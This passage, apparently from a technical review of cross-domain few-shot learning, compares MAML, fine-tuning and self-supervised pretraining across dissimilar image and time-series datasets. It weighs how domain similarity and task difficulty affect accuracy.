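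Another experiment used more varied training data by combining features from five networks, each pretrained on a different dataset and then fine-tuned. This raised average accuracy over all twelve tests from 67.2% to 68.7%. Accuracy rose most on satellite images, by about 3.5 points, and hardly at all on X-rays.

### Unfamiliar images or difficult ones?

Accuracy in these tests fell in the order that Guo and colleagues had predicted, from crops to X-rays. They took this as confirmation that performance depends on similarity to ordinary photographs. But X-rays may be hard to classify even for a model trained on them, so dissimilarity may not fully explain the low accuracy.

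*Understanding Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning Based on Domain Similarity and Few-Shot Difficulty* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2022) separated the two explanations. It measured similarity by comparing the average features of the source and target classes, using a network trained on ImageNet. It measured difficulty by training a network on a labeled 20% of the target dataset, then testing it on few-shot tasks from the rest. A dataset is difficult if accuracy is low even after this training.

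Of the eight datasets tested, X-rays were the most difficult, followed by skin lesions. Crop diseases were the easiest, followed by satellite pictures. Difficulty alone therefore predicts the order of scores that Guo and colleagues found. Similarity to ImageNet predicts it slightly less well, because satellite pictures were measured as closer to ImageNet than crop pictures were. A low score on X-rays is therefore weak evidence that a model failed to adapt.

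The same 2022 experiments by Oh, Kim and colleagues compared a network trained on all of ImageNet with labels to one trained on a fifth of the target images without labels, using a self-supervised method called SimCLR. On 1-shot crop disease tasks, the ImageNet network scored 74.2% and the self-supervised one 90.9%. On 5-shot satellite tasks, the scores were 84.7% and 87.8%. On 5-shot skin lesion and X-ray tasks, they were almost equal. When unlabelled images from the target domain are available, learning features from them may help more than any method of adapting features learned from photographs.

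### Why MAML falls behind

Huisman and colleagues try to explain why a simple baseline overtakes MAML when the test tasks become less like the training tasks. They call this baseline "fine-tuning", but it fits only a new head and leaves the body fixed, so it is the fixed-body version in Guo and colleagues' terms. They therefore need to explain why one set of fixed features transfers better than MAML's starting point.

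One explanation is that ordinary training has to separate all the training classes at once, while MAML doesn't have to learn distinctions that don't help after a few gradient steps on a small support set. This is useful when test tasks resemble training tasks. When they differ, a new task may need the missing distinctions, and a few gradient steps can't recover them.

MAML also specialises in the number of examples it trains on, so changing that number is another kind of task shift, even when the images stay the same. Huisman and colleagues varied the number of support images per class in training but always tested on 1-shot tasks. MAML did worse on these tasks the more support images per class it had trained with.

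The rest of the evidence is mixed. Ordinary training kept its advantage at separating all the test classes when Huisman and colleagues trained on miniImageNet and tested on birds, or the reverse. If such broad features explain transfer, models that separate all the classes better should also have higher few-shot accuracy. This held for the pretraining baseline in three of four settings. For MAML, the correlation between the two measures was −0.85 from miniImageNet to birds and +0.90 from birds to miniImageNet. Each correlation covers only three network designs with five runs each, so it may mostly reflect differences between the designs. Huisman and colleagues found no general relationship across the methods.

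In their experiments, how well MAML handled a shift depended on the depth of the network. With a four-layer network, it had the highest few-shot accuracy of the three methods they tested, even when the test images came from a different dataset. It fell behind with deeper networks, where its features separated the test classes less well.

*Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures* attributes MAML's problems to feature reuse. The argument is that if MAML's features just happen to suit the test classes, its accuracy will fall when those classes change, so a model needs to adapt quickly. The drop in accuracy is plausible, but feature reuse can't explain why MAML does worse than pretraining with a fixed body, which relies on feature reuse even more. The quality and breadth of the reused features must matter too.

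### Pretraining inside and outside the test domain

Few-shot learning is most useful when data are scarce, but the standard benchmarks supply thousands of labelled images of the same kind as the test images. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues measured how much those images help, using miniImageNet, CIFAR-FS, Omniglot, three other sets of characters and symbols, a set of music notation and a set of medical scans.

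For each dataset, they trained matching, prototypical and relation networks in three ways: on other classes from the same dataset, on one of the other seven datasets, or only on the support set of the test task. They call the first two "pretraining", but both use few-shot tasks, which is usually called meta-training. The table shows the gain in percentage points over training on the support set alone.

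| Test dataset | Training on the same dataset | Training on another dataset | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight | 33.41 | 23.75 | 9.66 |
| CIFAR-FS | 13.43 | 10.45 | 2.98 |
| miniImageNet | 9.97 | 7.95 | 2.02 |

Galan-Cuenca and colleagues describe the 9.66 points as an optimistic bias in the usual way of testing. Its exact size depends on how the gains are averaged. In their appendix, they average over all pairs of datasets and settings, and the gain from training on another dataset is 20.35 points instead of 23.75. The bias comes mainly from characters, symbols and music, where training on the same dataset gained about 37 to 46 points.

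On miniImageNet, the bias almost disappears, but this may be because the networks learned little from any source. They gained only 10 points from miniImageNet's own training classes, whereas ordinary training in Miranda and colleagues' test raised a small network's 5-shot accuracy by about 20 points over random weights. The Omniglot scores are also very low, with an average of only 62.3% on 5-way 1-shot tasks after training on other Omniglot characters. Matching networks had reached 98.1% in 2016.

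The experimental setup probably explains much of this. To treat all datasets alike, Galan-Cuenca and colleagues shrank every image to 40 by 40 pixels, less than a quarter of the pixels in a standard miniImageNet image. They trained on only 4,000 tasks and used three methods dating from 2016 to 2018. They warn that their scores may not be comparable with those from the usual image sizes. A stronger network might learn more from miniImageNet's training photographs, which might widen the gap.

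Adapting on the support set helped much more after a domain shift. Continuing to train the network on small practice tasks built from each test task's labelled support images added 7.69 points on average when the earlier training had used a different dataset from the test task, but only 1.37 points when it had used the same one.

Adaptation also helped more when there were more examples per class. After training on another dataset, it raised accuracy by 3.80 points with one example per class, 9.12 with five and 10.15 with ten. After training on the same dataset, it slightly reduced accuracy with one example and added 3.19 points with ten. If the averages are comparable, adaptation closed about two-thirds of the accuracy gap between training on another dataset and training on the same one.

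This is some of the clearest evidence that a distribution shift makes adaptation more valuable, because the networks and the adaptation procedure stay the same and only the earlier training data change. The gain also has to come largely from changes to the features, since matching and prototypical networks have no separate head to fit and continued training can help them only by changing the body. However, the gain comes from ordinary fine-tuning after meta-training, and the networks had not been trained to be easy to adapt in this way.

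The choice of source dataset mattered more than whether it had labels. One label-free method treats each image as its own class and uses altered copies as its examples. With adaptation, it gained 27.71 points, compared with 27.97 for training with labels. Choosing the best source instead of the worst added 11.2 points on average. Choosing a source from the same broad category, where one existed, came within a median of 2.41 points of the best choice. A score that combined many measures of similarity came within 1.37, but Galan-Cuenca and colleagues selected it using results from the same collection of datasets.

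Training on a different dataset can even work better than training on the test dataset's own training classes. On 20-way 5-shot Omniglot tasks, the best outside source led to 72.6% accuracy, against 61.7% for Omniglot's own training characters. Several of the other datasets also contain characters, with far more images of each than Omniglot has.

### Learned adaptation or ordinary fine-tuning?

*Meta-Learning and Universality* (2017) gave a good reason to expect meta-learning with MAML to cope well with a shift in task distribution. It compared MAML with recurrent networks, which have to learn their own way of using examples. MAML uses gradient descent, which remains a sensible procedure on unfamiliar tasks. On sine waves outside the training range, MAML kept improving when it took more than the five gradient steps it had trained for. But ordinary fine-tuning also uses gradient descent, so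 this argument favours MAML only over learners that don't use it.

*Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* gives better support to meta-learning. It compares first-order MAML and Reptile, two methods related to MAML, with ordinary training followed by fine-tuning. Reptile repeatedly adapts to a task and then moves its initial weights part of the way towards the adapted weights. The models had to detect faint signals in seismic recordings. They trained on simulated signals hidden in real noise, and one of the tests used recordings of real earthquakes.

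On the real earthquakes, the meta-learned models matched or outperformed the ordinarily trained ones in almost every setting. They also needed fewer fine-tuning steps and were less likely to overfit. Their advantage was largest with small networks or little data and mostly disappeared as both grew. This agrees with Huisman and colleagues' result for a four-layer network.

However, with plenty of earlier training data, both approaches did worse on the real earthquakes than a network trained from scratch on each new task. The accuracy figures also come from each method's best fine-tuning step, which a user couldn't identify without extra labelled data.

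Meta-learning also did well on the abstract visual problem of deciding whether shapes in an image are the same or different. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025), each task used a different style of drawing, and one style at a time was left out of training. A six-layer network trained with MAML scored about 95% on the unseen style in all but three cases. Puebla and Bowers had found in 2022 that much larger pretrained networks could not reliably generalise across the same tasks.

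These tasks share one rule and differ only in their drawings, so MAML may have learned good features for comparing shapes rather than a useful way to adapt its features. Repeating the experiment with ANIL, which keeps the network body fixed during a task, would help distinguish these explanations. A pretrained network fine-tuned on the same support examples would also be a fairer baseline.

Recent work on Guo and colleagues' four image datasets relies heavily on large pretrained networks and fine-tuning. *Reviving In-domain Fine-tuning Methods for Source-Free Cross-domain Few-shot Learning* (2026) fine-tunes a transformer for 100 passes on each target task. *When Semantics Saturate or Emerge* (2026) uses only the support set to adapt CLIP with LoRA, a method that freezes a network's original weights and trains small additions to them. In *Reclaiming Lost Text Layers for Source-Free Cross-Domain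 Few-Shot Learning* (2026), a version of CLIP adapted with LoRA had the highest average among recent CLIP-based methods compared on Meta-Dataset.

These methods do adapt their features, but researchers designed the procedure for doing so. Their networks are also pretrained on huge image collections, which may include some of the kinds of images that the tests treat as unfamiliar. Their success shows that fine-tuning works well after such pretraining, but not how it would compare with meta-learning given the same data.

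Researchers still use meta-training in this work. *SRasP* (2026) still uses miniImageNet as its source for eight target datasets, including Guo and colleagues' four. It pretrains a ResNet-10 in the ordinary way, then meta-trains it on few-shot tasks while altering the style of the images. This second stage is meant to make the pretrained features transfer better.

In the image comparisons where fine-tuning outperformed MAML, Guo et al. and Huisman et al. meta-trained on one dataset at a time, mostly miniImageNet, which does little to teach MAML how to change its features. The results show that MAML transfers poorly after training on narrow tasks, but not how it would do after training on tasks that required different features.
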